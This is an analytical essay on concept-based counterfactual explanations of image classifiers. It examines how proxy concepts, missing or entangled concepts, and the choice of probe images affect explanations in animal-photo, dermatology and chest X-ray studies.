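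The elephant list is almost no help. *Car* might suggest a street, but nobody would infer a building from *horse*, *cow*, *pedestal* and *bucket*. *Horse* and *cow* are probably proxies for *elephant*, which is not in the bank. They are the closest large animals in it, so adding them may make the embedding more like an elephant's.

A hint can also mislead by being too plausible. With *sand* deleted, *water* ranks first for both dogs and birds. *Water* counts as a hint because sand and water often appear together on beaches. But a developer who does not know that a concept is missing could easily believe that the model relies on water. This may even be partly true, if many of the training photographs showed beaches. The developer would have little reason to look further and might then add photographs of dogs on dry sand, which would leave the real correlation in place.

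Whether almost all lists contain hints therefore depends on what counts as a hint. Most of the lists point to roughly the right setting, but a developer would have a good chance of naming the object itself from about six: the two for *bed* and those for *car*, *keyboard*, *computer* and, because of *field*, dogs with *grass*. This count is a judgement made knowing the answers, and another reader might add or drop a few.

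### Concepts that appear whatever is missing

*Muzzle* appears in five of the nine dog lists, those for *bed*, *horse*, *water*, *fence* and *grass*. *Dog* also appears in five, and seven of the nine lists contain at least one of the two. Both are sensible corrections because the search has to make the model answer "dog", and a more dog-like embedding helps with that whatever caused the mistake. *Muzzle* may be especially useful when the model has answered "cat", because one of the collections in *OV-PARTS* labels muzzles on dogs, horses, cows and sheep but not on cats.

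*Inside arm* appears in five of the seven cat lists. It is probably part of a sofa or an armchair, since *OV-PARTS* lists *arm* and *back pillow* as parts of both, and the CCE bank also has entries for *outside arm* and *back pillow*. The concept is absent from the cat list for *grass*, the only one of the seven deleted concepts that usually belongs outdoors. It may therefore indicate an indoor setting, but it cannot help a developer tell whether the missing concept is a keyboard or a mirror.

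Abid and colleagues describe the dog-and-bed list as a success because every entry is related either to the class or to the planted concept. But *dog* does not help identify the missing concept, a bed, and a developer looking at a misclassified dog already knows that making it more dog-like would help.

Such concepts can also rank first when the true concept is available, as *dog* and *muzzle* sometimes did for the snow model. Abid and colleagues report that *bus* could similarly reach the top two for the car model when *car* was available. So *bus* may already have been near the top of the car model's list before *car* was removed. Comparing the top five concepts before and after the removal would show what changed, but the paper gives only the lists from afterwards.

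Averaging the ranks favours concepts that do moderately well on every photograph. Suppose one concept ranks 1st on 30 photographs and 60th on the other 20, while a second ranks 15th on all 50. Their averages are 24.6 and 15, so the second concept ranks higher overall, though it never reached the top ten. Abid and colleagues do not publish the average ranks, so *mountain* might typically have been 2nd or 20th. A developer who runs the search on a single mistake could get quite different concepts.

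### Does a richer bank help?

Abid and colleagues argue from the experiment that the bank should be rich, because a rich enough bank can help a user identify a planted concept that it lacks. The results for *bed* and *snow* support them. With *bed* deleted, the bank still contained *bedclothes*, *headboard*, *footboard*, *pillow* and *bedroom*, and the search found some of these for both dogs and cats. *Snow* was the only wintry concept in the bank, and deleting it produced one of the weaker lists.

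Other rows show that the search does not always return a related concept that is still in the bank. *Armchair* and *bench* stayed in the bank when *chair* was deleted, but neither reached the top five for dogs or bears. *Dining room* was also available for the bears, but the search returned only things found in a dining room. For the elephants, the bank still had *house*, *street*, *balcony* and *chimney*, but the search returned none of them.

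Deleting only *bed* is also a mild test, because the bank still contains most other bedroom concepts. A bank built for one purpose and used for another may lack a whole subject, as the general bank did for X-rays before Abid and colleagues added clinical concepts. A harder test would delete *bed* along with every other bedroom concept.

### A test with readers who do not know the answer

Abid and colleagues knew which concept they had deleted when they judged each list, which made hints easier to find. For dogs with *horse* deleted, the list includes *motorbike* and *bicycle*, and someone who knows the answer may notice that people ride all three. But *motorbike* also appears in the dog lists for *car* and *grass*, so the connection may be a coincidence. Abid and colleagues did not score the hints. They also did not report lists from the control model with the same concepts deleted, so we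 can't tell which names the search would return for the same photographs if the model had learned no planted correlation.

No later study appears to have repeated the experiment on newer models. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) reviews other tests that remove a concept from the image, for example by painting over its pixels, or from the model, by setting parameters to zero. These tests measure whether a prediction depends on the concept, not which concept a search returns when the right one is unavailable.

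The closest independent evidence is less encouraging. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays. They added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one age group, so that the models learned to rely on the added signal. They then computed the sensitivity scores that Kim and colleagues introduced. When they compared only the scores for the other concepts, they found no significant difference between these models and a normal one. A non-significant result does not prove that the scores were the same, and a hospital tag is not closely related to any clinical concept, whereas a bed is closely related to several household objects. Even so, the result suggests that it may not be possible to tell from the other concepts' scores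 that a concept is missing.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals, but not the other. For a classifier that relied on such a signal, the median rating without any explanation was 4 in both groups. With concept scores, the median fell to 2 in the informed group but only to 3, the midpoint of the scale, in the uninformed group.

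A similar study could show how informative CCE's proxies are. Readers would see the class and the five names, without being told whether the bank was missing a concept, and would write down what they thought the model relied on. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) asked this kind of question about sets of images. Its 72 participants named the concept behind a set in one or two words, or wrote "no pattern" if they could not. For CCE, some lists would come from the full bank and some from the reduced one, and each would have a counterpart from the control model. If readers guessed "snow" as often from the control model's lists as from the others, the names would carry no information about the planted correlation.

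The scoring would need to be strict. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), which evaluates concepts found in collections of text, has a language model mark each proposed concept as correct if it is even partly related to a known answer. Under that rule, *mountain* would probably count as correct for snow, water and sand. It would be better to have readers also choose the missing concept from the 15 distinct concepts that Abid and colleagues planted, where random guessing would be right about 7% of the time. This would also show which lists are too similar to tell apart. For example, the dog lists for *chair* and *bed* share *sofa*, *bedclothes* and *dog*, so many readers might answer "bed" to both. The study would need more than the original 20 scenarios. If readers solved 12 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 36% to 81%.

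## Why did "water" and "ashcan" appear as explanations for errors on skin images?

In the animal experiments, Abid and colleagues removed one concept from a bank that otherwise suited the photographs. They also used the same bank of everyday concepts on photographs of skin diseases, but it lacks most of what a dermatologist looks for. On these photographs, the search sometimes returned *water* or *ashcan* (American English for dustbin) as the explanation for a wrong diagnosis.

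### The skin model and its bank

The photographs came from Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of 16,577 images from two online dermatology atlases, labeled with the disease and the patient's skin type on a scale from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest) (Groh, 2021, *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology*). Abid and colleagues took a ResNet18 already trained on ImageNet and trained only a small two-layer classifier on top of it to choose among 114 skin conditions. The model chose the right condition for about 20% of images, compared with about 1% for random guessing.

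They added eight concepts for this task to the 168 everyday ones: *defocus blur*, *zoom blur*, *motion blur*, *brightness*, *contrast*, *zoom*, *skin hair* and *dark skin type*. They made the first six by distorting or cropping photographs. Most had 25 example images and 25 counterexamples, but *skin hair* had 10 of each.

All eight describe the photograph or the patient rather than a disease. The bank had no entry for scales, crusts, ulcers or raised patches, which dermatologists use to tell one condition from another. The nearest entries were general terms such as *redness* and *blotchy*.

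Abid and colleagues suggest that the vectors for *water* and *ashcan* may resemble skin textures for which the bank has no concept, but they did not measure the resemblance. They write that the two concepts "sometimes" appeared, but do not report how often.

### What the ashcan classifier learned

Both concepts easily passed the quality check, which required 70% accuracy on held-out images. The classifier for *water* scored 98% and the one for *ashcan* 88%. But the held-out images were everyday photographs, like the ones that defined the concepts. The test therefore showed that the classifier can tell pictures with ashcans from other everyday pictures, but not what the same vector responds to in a close-up of a rash.

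In an invented example, the *ashcan* vector combines two perpendicular directions, with a weight of 0.8 on round containers and 0.6 on dull, mottled surfaces. Both parts help to find ashcans in a street scene. Photographs of skin contain no containers, so they hardly differ along the first direction, and almost all the variation in their *ashcan* margins comes from the second. On skin, the concept therefore in effect detects mottled surfaces, despite its name. Its cosine with the direction for mottled surfaces is 0.6, the same as for the proxy in the earlier worked example, where that was enough to correct the prediction.

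*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that a classifier of this kind can succeed even on vectors that have no causal connection to the network's output. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed how unreliable the classifier's accuracy is even on everyday images, and they name CCE among the methods that use it to judge a concept vector.

Scale may also have favoured the everyday concepts, because it depends on the images that define each concept. A network trained on everyday photographs probably represents those photographs as far more varied than close-ups of skin. Adding one unit of *ashcan* could then move an image's representation much further than adding one unit of a concept defined with skin photographs, for the same penalty. The validity constraints would not prevent this, because they allow the search to add *ashcan* up to the level of the most ashcan-like everyday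 photograph, which is probably far beyond the level in any picture of skin. Abid and colleagues do not report the scales, so it is hard to say how much this mattered.

### Other possible causes

The missing-texture explanation is plausible, but it doesn't make clear why *ashcan* would match better than *blotchy*, *leather* or *granite*. These were also in the bank, and a person would compare them to diseased skin. Either the network represents texture similarity differently from how a person would judge it, or the match had another cause.

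Alternatively, these concepts may have matched by chance. In two of the published examples, the model mistook allergic contact dermatitis for other conditions with probabilities of only 19% and 13%. The correct answer had an even lower probability, so the cross-entropy was high and any vector that raised that probability could reduce it substantially. When a model is this unsure, small changes in many directions can change its answer, and some of the 168 everyday vectors will roughly align with one of those directions.

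Another possibility is that the label was wrong. Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) note in *SkinCon* that nobody confirmed the diagnoses in Fitzpatrick17k by biopsy, and that some of its images do not show skin. If the model was right and the label wrong, no concept in any bank explains the "mistake", but the search still returns whichever concepts move the embedding towards the wrong label.

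Adding the missing textures to the bank would test the conjecture. If *ashcan* was a proxy for, say, scaly skin, its score should fall sharply once the bank includes *scale*. The score should change less if *ashcan* was a chance match or the label was wrong. Daneshjou and colleagues have since published the labelled images needed for this test, but they ran the search with clinical concepts alone, so it did not compare them with concepts like *ashcan*.

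### Discarding the absurd suggestions

Abid and colleagues say a practitioner can "easily discard" suggestions like these and update the concept bank over time. This is reasonable for *ashcan*. A dermatologist will not believe that a rash was misdiagnosed because the image lacked an ashcan, so the suggestion wastes a few seconds but does no harm.

The advice relies on the reader noticing that a name is absurd, but the same overlap of vectors that produces *ashcan* can also produce a plausible name such as *redness* or *skin hair*. If the choice of proxy had nothing to do with meaning, about 95% of proxies would come from the 168 everyday concepts, and a reader would reject most of them. The other 5% would come from the eight added concepts, and a reader would probably accept them, along with the few everyday concepts that make sense on skin. These proportions are only illustrative, but if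 absurd suggestions are common in a set of results, some of the sensible-looking ones are probably proxies too. A practitioner who deletes the absurd names and keeps the rest removes the evidence that the remaining names may be unreliable.

Discarding *ashcan* can also make the explanation worse. If it contributed much of the correction, the remaining concepts may not correct the prediction without it. The practitioner might then delete *ashcan* from the bank, rerun the search, and delete the next-best match too if it is something like *bucket*. Someone who keeps deleting concepts this way will eventually get an explanation that looks reasonable, regardless of what the model relies on.

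Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues describe a related risk of confirmation bias. Researchers closely examine an unnamed direction that an algorithm finds in embedding space to work out what it represents, but they rarely question a vector they have trained to represent a chosen concept. They would question *ashcan* because the name looks wrong for a skin image, but they could accept *dark skin type* without checking what its vector represents.

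### "Dark skin type"

For allergic contact dermatitis, Abid and colleagues examined 24 photographs of dark skin that the model had misclassified. In 23 of them, *dark skin type* was among the three concepts with the most negative scores. They conclude that this reflects a bias in the training data.

Apart from the search, there is good reason to expect trouble with dark skin. The training images for the condition included 259 of the lightest skin types, 137 of the intermediate types and only 24 of the darkest. The darkest types make up about 6% of the images for this condition, compared with about 14% of all images in the collection that have a skin-type label. *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology* also reports that a classifier trained on these photographs is most accurate on skin types similar to those in its training data.

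(The number 24 appears both as the count of dark-skin training images and as the count of mistakes in the test set. A random split of 80% for training and 20% for testing would leave about six test images for every 24 in training, so one of the figures may refer to the whole collection. In that case some of the 24 mistakes would be on images that the model had trained on.)

The search result of 23 out of 24 is weaker than it seems, because few concepts could receive a negative score. The validity constraints allow one only for concepts detected in the photograph. On a picture of dark skin, *dark skin type* normally qualifies, while *bathtub* and *bus* should not. Abid and colleagues do not say how many concepts qualified.

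The most obvious alternative explanation is lighting. Groh notes that a common way of computing skin tone from a photograph gives different results under different lighting, so skin tone and lighting are hard to separate in an image. A vector learned from 25 photographs of dark skin and 25 of light skin could easily include some of the difference in exposure. The bank contained *brightness*, *contrast*, *blackness* and *redness*, but the paper does not give their ranks. *Brightness* could hardly have appeared among the negative scores in any case, because correcting a photograph that was too dark would mean adding brightness, which gives a positive score, so the skin tone and lighting explanations would have been on separate lists.

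The disease may also look different on dark skin because redness is harder to see. The model may depend on visible redness and fail when it is faint. More photographs of dark-skinned patients would help with this, and also if the model had learned to associate the condition with light skin, but they would help less if the problem was underexposure.

In the same experiment, the search attributed other mistakes to blur, too little zoom and body hair. A dermatologist confirmed that all these could plausibly make the images difficult. This kind of review helps rule out nonsensical explanations, but a plausible proxy would also pass it.

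### "Lateral view"

The chest X-ray result looks even stronger, since *lateral view* ranked first for all 150 mistakes. Strong independent evidence also supports it. The model had been trained only on frontal views from the US National Institutes of Health, and a cardiologist expected such a model to fail on side views.

The model's average AUC fell from 0.903 on images from the hospital that supplied its training data to 0.779 on images from Stanford. AUC is the probability that a random image with the disease scores higher than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The drop may have several causes besides the camera angle.

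Here too, the bank offered few clinical alternatives. Besides *lateral view* and the everyday concepts, it held only *AP view* (one of the frontal positions), *cardiomegaly* (an enlarged heart), *atelectasis* (collapse of part of a lung), the patient's gender and an age under 24. *AP view* should be absent from a side view, so the search could only add it. No concept represented the hospital, the X-ray machine or the exposure. All 150 images came from Stanford, so a difference in equipment would have affected all of them. If some of the counterexamples for *lateral view* came from another hospital, the concept's vector would also partly represent the difference between hospitals.

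The 150 results are also closer to one repeated finding than to 150 independent ones, because the classifier has only two answers. If Abid and colleagues took the embedding from just before a linear last layer, as in the animal experiments, the gradient has one direction for every collapsed lung that the model missed and the opposite direction for every false alarm. Removing *lateral view* can then correct only one of these two kinds of mistake, so it could receive a negative score in all 150 cases only if all 150 mistakes were of the same kind. The products of scale and cosine would then rank the concepts in the same order every time, and only the validity limits would vary between images.

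*Lateral view* is still very probably a real cause of the mistakes, but the training data are better evidence for this than the 150 scores.

### Banks with only medical concepts

Later medical studies offer few examples as strange as *ashcan*, partly because their concept banks contain no everyday objects. Daneshjou and colleagues, including two of CCE's developers, had dermatologists label 3,230 images from Fitzpatrick17k with 48 clinical terms. They then ran CCE on DeepDerm, which classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant, using the 22 terms that had at least 50 images. For one malignant lesion that DeepDerm had classified as benign, CCE returned *telangiectasia* (small visible blood vessels), *ulcer* and *friable* (tissue that bleeds easily) as concepts to add. All three are known signs of skin cancer.

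This concept bank suits the task better, and more of its concepts are likely to be true ones or useful hints. But any proxies it returns will also have clinical names, so readers can no longer spot the bad ones because they sound absurd. DeepDerm's AUC on the test images was only 0.595, not far above chance, yet the explanation could have come from a textbook. So the explanation cannot show that the model judges lesions as a dermatologist would.

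The closest thing to an implausible result in that study is the weight a second model gave to *scar*. This model scores each image on the 22 concepts and classifies it from those scores. It treated *scar* as evidence that a lesion was benign, with a weight of −0.711. Daneshjou and colleagues comment that scars are common in harmless conditions, but that recurrent skin cancers can appear near the scar from an earlier removal. Unlike the problem with *ashcan*, which anyone can see, this one takes a specialist to notice.

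Sadashivaiah, Yan and Hendler (2024), in *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathology Models using Textual Concepts*, used a similar search to find what would change a normal X-ray into one with a given disease. They used 192 chest-related concepts, defined by phrases instead of images. When the concepts included the name of the disease, that name ranked first in 98% to 100% of cases. After they removed it, related signs ranked highest, such as *increased cardiac diameter* for an enlarged heart. This is an easier test than deleting *snow* or *bed*, because some of the remaining concepts nearly restate the diagnosis.

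They also checked how many of the main signs listed by radiologists appeared among the top five concepts. For an enlarged heart, which has one main sign, the figure was 97% to 100%, depending on the model. For fluid around the lungs, which has two, it was 43% to 50%. The team had added any listed sign that the bank lacked, so gaps in the bank don't explain the missing signs. The measure counts only the expected signs, so it can be high even if four of the top five concepts are artifacts.

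## How much does the answer depend on the images used to define the concepts?

A concept bank lists names, but the search uses only the concepts' vectors, which come from the probe dataset. Two banks with the same names can therefore produce different explanations for the same prediction if different photographs define their concepts. A proxy can then appear in the explanation even when the bank lists the true concept.

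Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* by keeping the model fixed and changing the images. The model was a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into the 365 kinds of scene in Places365. The images came from two probe datasets, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). Both belong to Broden and have labels for objects and their parts.

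### Two explanations of one classifier

The simplest method Ramaswamy and colleagues tried is a regression on concept labels, with a penalty that keeps the list of concepts short. They published the concepts with the largest coefficients for ten randomly chosen classes, including these six.

| Scene class | On both lists | Only with ADE20k | Only with Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|
| hockey arena | none | grandstand, goal, ice-rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
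| corn field | sky | field, plant, streetlight | tire, dog, water, signboard |
| legislative chamber | none | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness-stand | mic, book, paper |
| bedroom | bed | cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| car showroom | car | light, trade-name, floor, wall | stage, grandstand, baby-buggy, ground |
| tree farm | tree | hedge, land, path, pole | tent, sheep, mountain, rock |

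The two lists share exactly one concept in eight of the ten classes and none in the other two, hockey arenas and legislative chambers. In five of those eight, the shared concept, such as *car*, *bed* or *tree*, has the largest coefficient on both lists. Changing the images therefore often leaves the strongest concept in place but replaces most of the others.

Pascal's explanation for hockey arenas uses *plaything* and *road*, from which nobody would infer a hockey arena. Missing concepts are at most part of the reason. The paper does not say whether Pascal labels ice rinks, so *ice-rink* could be absent from the labels or merely rare in the images. But Pascal does label grandstands, because *grandstand* appears in its explanation for car showrooms, and the regression did not use that concept for hockey arenas. Pascal may also contain very few pictures that the model classifies as hockey arenas.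 The regression would then have little to learn from, and might pick up whatever those few pictures happen to show.

For the corn field, the likely cause is what else the photographs show. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. If Pascal's fields are mostly backgrounds for animals and vehicles, *dog* and *tire* help predict which images the model calls corn fields, even if the model ignores both. The images for other classes differ in similar ways. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible, while ADE20k's show whole bedrooms.

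Two explanations of the same model may each accurately describe the images used to produce them. But if a concept matters only with images from the Pascal dataset, it is of little help to a developer in predicting how the model will treat other photographs. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that such explanations apply only to images like those in the probe dataset, and they recommend choosing a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data.

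Ramaswamy and colleagues also estimated how far each dataset falls short of this. They replaced the model's last layer with a new one trained on the probe images to reproduce the model's own predictions. The original layer would reproduce all of them by definition. The new one reproduced 75.7% with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal, even though it used the whole embedding, not just a list of concepts. They call these figures strict upper bounds on how much of the model a concept-based explanation can account for. That claim is too strong, because a new layer for 365 classes has far more weights to estimate than a short list of concepts does, and some of the shortfall may come from having too few images. The figures are still a reason for caution about Pascal in particular.

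### Neurons that change their labels

The choice of images also affects the labels given to single neurons. Ramaswamy and colleagues applied Network Dissection, the method for which Bau and colleagues built Broden. The method compares the image areas where a neuron is strongly active with the areas that people have labelled, and names the neuron after the concept that overlaps most.

The same 123 neurons were labelled with two datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. According to the paper's main text, 60 of them received very different labels, but the appendix gives the number as 69 and lists every one, so 69 is more reliable. Neuron 239, for example, is a *pool-table* neuron according to ADE20k and a *horse* neuron according to Pascal. Other differences among the 69 are smaller. Some neurons are labelled *car* with one dataset and *bus* with the other, or *sea* and *boat*, and either label would be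 a fair hint at the other.

Neuron 239 might respond to both pool tables and horses. To check for this, Ramaswamy and colleagues looked up each neuron's scores for both of its labels, and found that only 7 of the 69 neurons responded clearly to both. The check could miss some, because the score is the overlap as a share of the combined area, with both added up over many images. A rare concept therefore scores low even if the neuron responds strongly to it. *Horse* scored only 0.011 for neuron 239 in ADE20k, which could mean either that the neuron doesn't respond to the horses there or that the dataset has very few of them.

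### The same name, nearly unrelated vectors

For concept activation vectors, the comparison is more direct. Ramaswamy and colleagues took 32 concepts that were reasonably common in the two datasets and trained a vector for each concept on each dataset. The vectors recognised their concepts well in new images from the same dataset, with an average AUC of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal. But the average cosine between the two vectors for the same concept was only 0.087, which corresponds to an angle of about 85 degrees. (The paper's text gives 0.078. The 32 published values have a mean of 0.087 and a median of 0.078.)

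The most similar pair, for *ceiling*, had a cosine of 0.267. The cosines for *rock*, *plate* and *sofa* were slightly negative. Cosines between random directions in a 512-dimensional space mostly fall within 0.09 of zero, as do those of 18 of the 32 pairs. Two concepts defined with the same collection of images can have more similar directions than one concept defined with two collections, as *sink* and *toilet* did in the network that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues studied.

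Accurate classifiers can disagree this much because several directions may separate images with a concept from images without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sofa always shifts an image's embedding by 2 along each of two perpendicular directions. In one dataset, embeddings vary little along the first direction, with a standard deviation of 1, and a lot along the second, with a standard deviation of 5. In the other dataset, it is the reverse. The best separating vector divides each part of the shift by the variance in that direction, which gives

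(2/1, 2/25) = (2, 0.08) for the first dataset

(2/25, 2/1) = (0.08, 2) for the second

The cosine between these two vectors is 0.08, even though a sofa has the same effect on the embedding in both datasets. The vectors differ because each classifier relies on the direction that is less noisy in its own images. If the variation is normally distributed, each classifier has an AUC of about 0.93 on its own dataset and about 0.62 on the other.

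The choice of images can change the outcome of the search. If the model's gradient lies along the first direction, the first *sofa* vector has a cosine similarity of almost 1 with the gradient, while the second has one of 0.04. *Sofa* could then rank first in the explanation with one bank and be missing from it with the other.

Taking the difference between the average embeddings, as Pahde and colleagues recommend, would give the same vector for both datasets in this example. This method would not help if sofas appeared with sleeping dogs in one dataset and coffee tables in the other.

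Ramaswamy and colleagues do not report how well each vector detects its concept in the other dataset, or how similar two vectors for the same concept would be if they were learned from separate halves of one dataset. The second comparison would show how much of the disagreement between vectors is due to chance. A concept found in 1% of images has only about 120 positive training examples in ADE20k and 60 in Pascal, which is few for learning a vector with 512 dimensions.

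### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Someone who explains the class "bedroom" by the concept *bed* usually assumes that the model recognises the bed and uses it to recognise the bedroom. This is doubtful if beds are harder for a network to recognise than bedrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore trained linear classifiers for the Broden concepts on the embeddings of a ResNet18 and compared their performance with that of the scene classifier on its own classes. They measured both by normalised average precision, which is high when images that contain the concept rank above those that do not, and corrects for how common each concept is. The median was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scene classes.

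They then looked at how another method, Interpretable Basis Decomposition, which represents each prediction as a weighted sum of concept vectors plus a residual, explains ten scene classes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and all five of its main concepts scored lower: *toilet* (39.9%), *shower* (18.8%), *countertop* (12.6%), *bathtub* (11.1%) and *screen door* (9.6%). A network that can barely recognise screen doors is unlikely to depend on them to recognise bathrooms. Across the ten classes, 36 of the 50 listed concepts were harder to learn than the class they explained.

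The argument is weaker for *toilet*, which is almost as easy to learn as "bathroom". A model can also combine weak signals into a strong one. Five independent signals that each give an AUC of 0.76 can together give about 0.94, so a bathroom could be easier to recognise than any of the things in it even if the model relied on all of them. A low score may also reflect the probe dataset more than the network. Some of the concept classifiers had little more than ten positive examples, while the scene classifier had a large training set made for its classes.

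Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class, and keeping explanations to fewer than 32 concepts. They describe learnability as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. In their results, indoor stores scored 20.4% for learnability, *shelf* 4.2% and *shanties* 72.5%, so the filter would remove *shelf* from the explanation of an indoor store and keep *shanties*.

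### Different samples from the same collection

A vector also depends on which images an analyst picks from a single collection. Kim, Oh and colleagues, who argue for defining concepts with words instead, measured this in *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space* (2023), using the images that Abid and colleagues had used for CCE. For each concept, they randomly drew 30 images with it and 30 without it, trained a vector, and repeated the process with a second draw. The two vectors for *stripe* had a cosine of 0.73, an angle of about 43 degrees, and similar gaps were common among the 170 concepts. They illustrate the *stripe* vectors with a principal component analysis and do not make clear whether the cosine was calculated in the full space. With 100 images to draw from, two samples of 30 would have about nine in common, so vectors trained on completely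 separate samples might agree even less.

They then ran CCE with both sets of vectors and compared the resulting concept rankings. They describe the correlation between the rankings as very low, but show it only as a plot. The sparsity penalty makes some instability likely, but the test is also harsher than normal use in two ways. CCE normally has 100 images of each kind per concept, which should make the vectors steadier. The correlation also covers the whole ranking, where most concepts probably score close to zero, so their order means little. The paper does not report how often the top three concepts change, which a developer who reads only those would want to know.

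A cosine of 0.73 is still far higher than the average of 0.087 between ADE20k and Pascal. The two experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but the kind of photograph seems to matter more than which photographs of that kind an analyst picks.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied how much the vector varies when the images that show the concept stay fixed and the random images used for contrast change. They proved, under some technical assumptions, that the variance of the vector is inversely proportional to the number of random images. Experiments on images, text and tables, and on models that combine images with text, gave roughly the same result.

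In 2017, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced a score that gives the share of a class's images with positive sensitivity to a concept. Using more images did not always stabilise this score, because a tiny change in the concept vector can switch the sign of a sensitivity that is almost zero. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging the score over many runs, each with a moderate number of random images. For a stable vector, they recommend using the difference of averages in a single run with as many random images as possible.

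This advice doesn't address the disagreement between ADE20k and Pascal. As N grows, the vector converges, but its limit depends on the fixed concept images and on the collection that supplies the random ones. Two analysts who follow the advice, one using Pascal and the other ADE20k, could each get the same vector on every run and still disagree with each other.

### The images without the concept

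The choice of contrasting images can change what a vector means. Nicolson and colleagues showed this in 2024 with a melanoma classifier and clinical concepts such as regular and irregular streaks. When the contrasting images were random skin images, the concept classifiers were right only 50–65% of the time (guessing would give 50%). With images that dermatologists had labelled as lacking the feature altogether, accuracy rose to 60–75%. But a vector that separates irregular streaks from no streaks may mostly represent streaks, in which case regular streaks would also score highly on it. Isolating irregularity would require contrasting irregular streaks with regular ones, which is probably a harder distinction to learn.

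Kim, Oh and colleagues report in the appendix to *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation* that a few of their contrasting images contained the concept they were supposed to lack. They had collected images from Google for a second set of tests and used pictures of other concepts for contrast.

Even the position of a concept in the example images can matter. When Nicolson and colleagues used examples with stripes only on the left, the vector gave almost no weight to the right side of the image, so it represented "stripes on the left" even if it was labelled "stripes". This problem affects layers that retain information about position. CCE is less affected because it normally uses an embedding that averages over the whole image.

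### Green and grass

Many of the example images for *green* contain grass, and most of those for *grass* are green. A classifier can therefore recognise *grass* partly by its colour, and the *grass* vector then responds to other green things. Kim, Oh and colleagues used CCE to find what would have to change in a picture of a Granny Smith apple for the model to label it "strawberry" instead. CCE gave *grass* a large negative score, although the picture contains no grass. Under CCE's default rules, this means that its *grass* classifier wrongly detected grass in the picture.

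*Green* was also in the bank and would have been a much better answer, so *grass* is not a proxy for a concept the bank lacks, although a reader would see the same kind of mistake. Adding concepts to the bank does not prevent this mistake if the images used to define the concepts do not distinguish them. Kim, Oh and colleagues show several similar cases, but they chose these to illustrate the advantages of their own method and do not report how often CCE names something that is not in the picture.

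Better images would address the cause. An analyst could add green cars and green walls to the examples of *green*, dry yellow grass to the examples of *grass*, and green objects without grass to the images that contrast with *grass*. The analyst would have to notice each pair of concepts that tend to occur together, then find suitable images for it.

In 2025, Erogullari and colleagues proposed a way to separate such pairs without new images. Their method pushes concept vectors towards right angles, and in a targeted version the analyst lists the pairs to separate and gives them extra weight. They tested the general method on computer-generated birds, designed so that 70% of those with a given beak also had a particular tail. The vectors for beaks and tails became almost perpendicular and still detected their concepts nearly as well as before.

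For *green* and *grass*, however, putting the two vectors at right angles does not determine which one keeps the colour. The method could remove the greenness from *grass*, as the analyst wants, remove the grass from *green*, or do some of each. If nearly all the example images show green grass, recognition accuracy on those images would differ little between these outcomes. Accuracy on a few pictures of green apples and dry grass would be a better test.

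## Do concepts defined by words instead of images remove the problem?

Finding better example images for every pair of entangled concepts takes a lot of work. In 2023, Kim, Oh and colleagues defined each concept with a phrase instead. Adding *snow* to a concept bank then only requires typing the word, so a bank can leave out fewer concepts. But the new vector represents snow only if the model that supplies it associates the word with images of snow.

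### How a phrase becomes a vector

That model is usually CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. One part of CLIP turns an image into a vector, and another turns a text into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained the two parts together on images and their captions, so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. The CLIP score is the cosine similarity between an image's vector and a text's vector. CLIP can therefore score any phrase against any image without labelled examples. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) lists 29 systems that use concepts from large pretrained models, and 28 of them rely on CLIP.

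CounTEX, a method by Kim, Oh and colleagues, computes a concept's direction from two prompts. For *furry*, the prompts are "A photo of furry object" and the neutral "A photo of object". CounTEX subtracts the neutral prompt's vector from the other prompt's vector and scales the difference to length 1. The subtraction removes whatever the two prompts have in common. The wording varies with the type of concept. For a scene, the concept prompt is "A photo of object on" followed by the scene's name.

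This direction lies in CLIP's embedding space, but the classifier has its own embedding space. Kim, Oh and colleagues therefore trained two small neural networks to translate between the spaces, one each way. Each network learns to predict one model's embedding of an image from the other's. The training needs images but no labels, because both models can compute an embedding for any image. The researchers then trained the two networks together so that an embedding translated into CLIP's space and back changes as little as possible.

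To explain a prediction, CounTEX translates the photograph's embedding into CLIP's space, adds the weighted concept directions, translates the result back and runs the rest of the classifier on it. Like CCE, it searches for a small set of weights that changes the prediction to a chosen class. It also penalises large moves and stops once the prediction changes. It has no validity constraints, so it can "remove" a concept that the photograph doesn't contain.

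The reason that proxies score well in CCE also applies here. For small steps, adding concept i with weight wᵢ raises the lead of the chosen class by

wᵢ × (Jvᵢ · g)

where vᵢ is the concept's direction in CLIP's space, g is the gradient of the lead in the classifier's space, and the matrix J describes how the return translation converts small moves from one space to the other. If *snow* is missing from a list of phrases, another phrase whose translated direction overlaps with g can still take its place.

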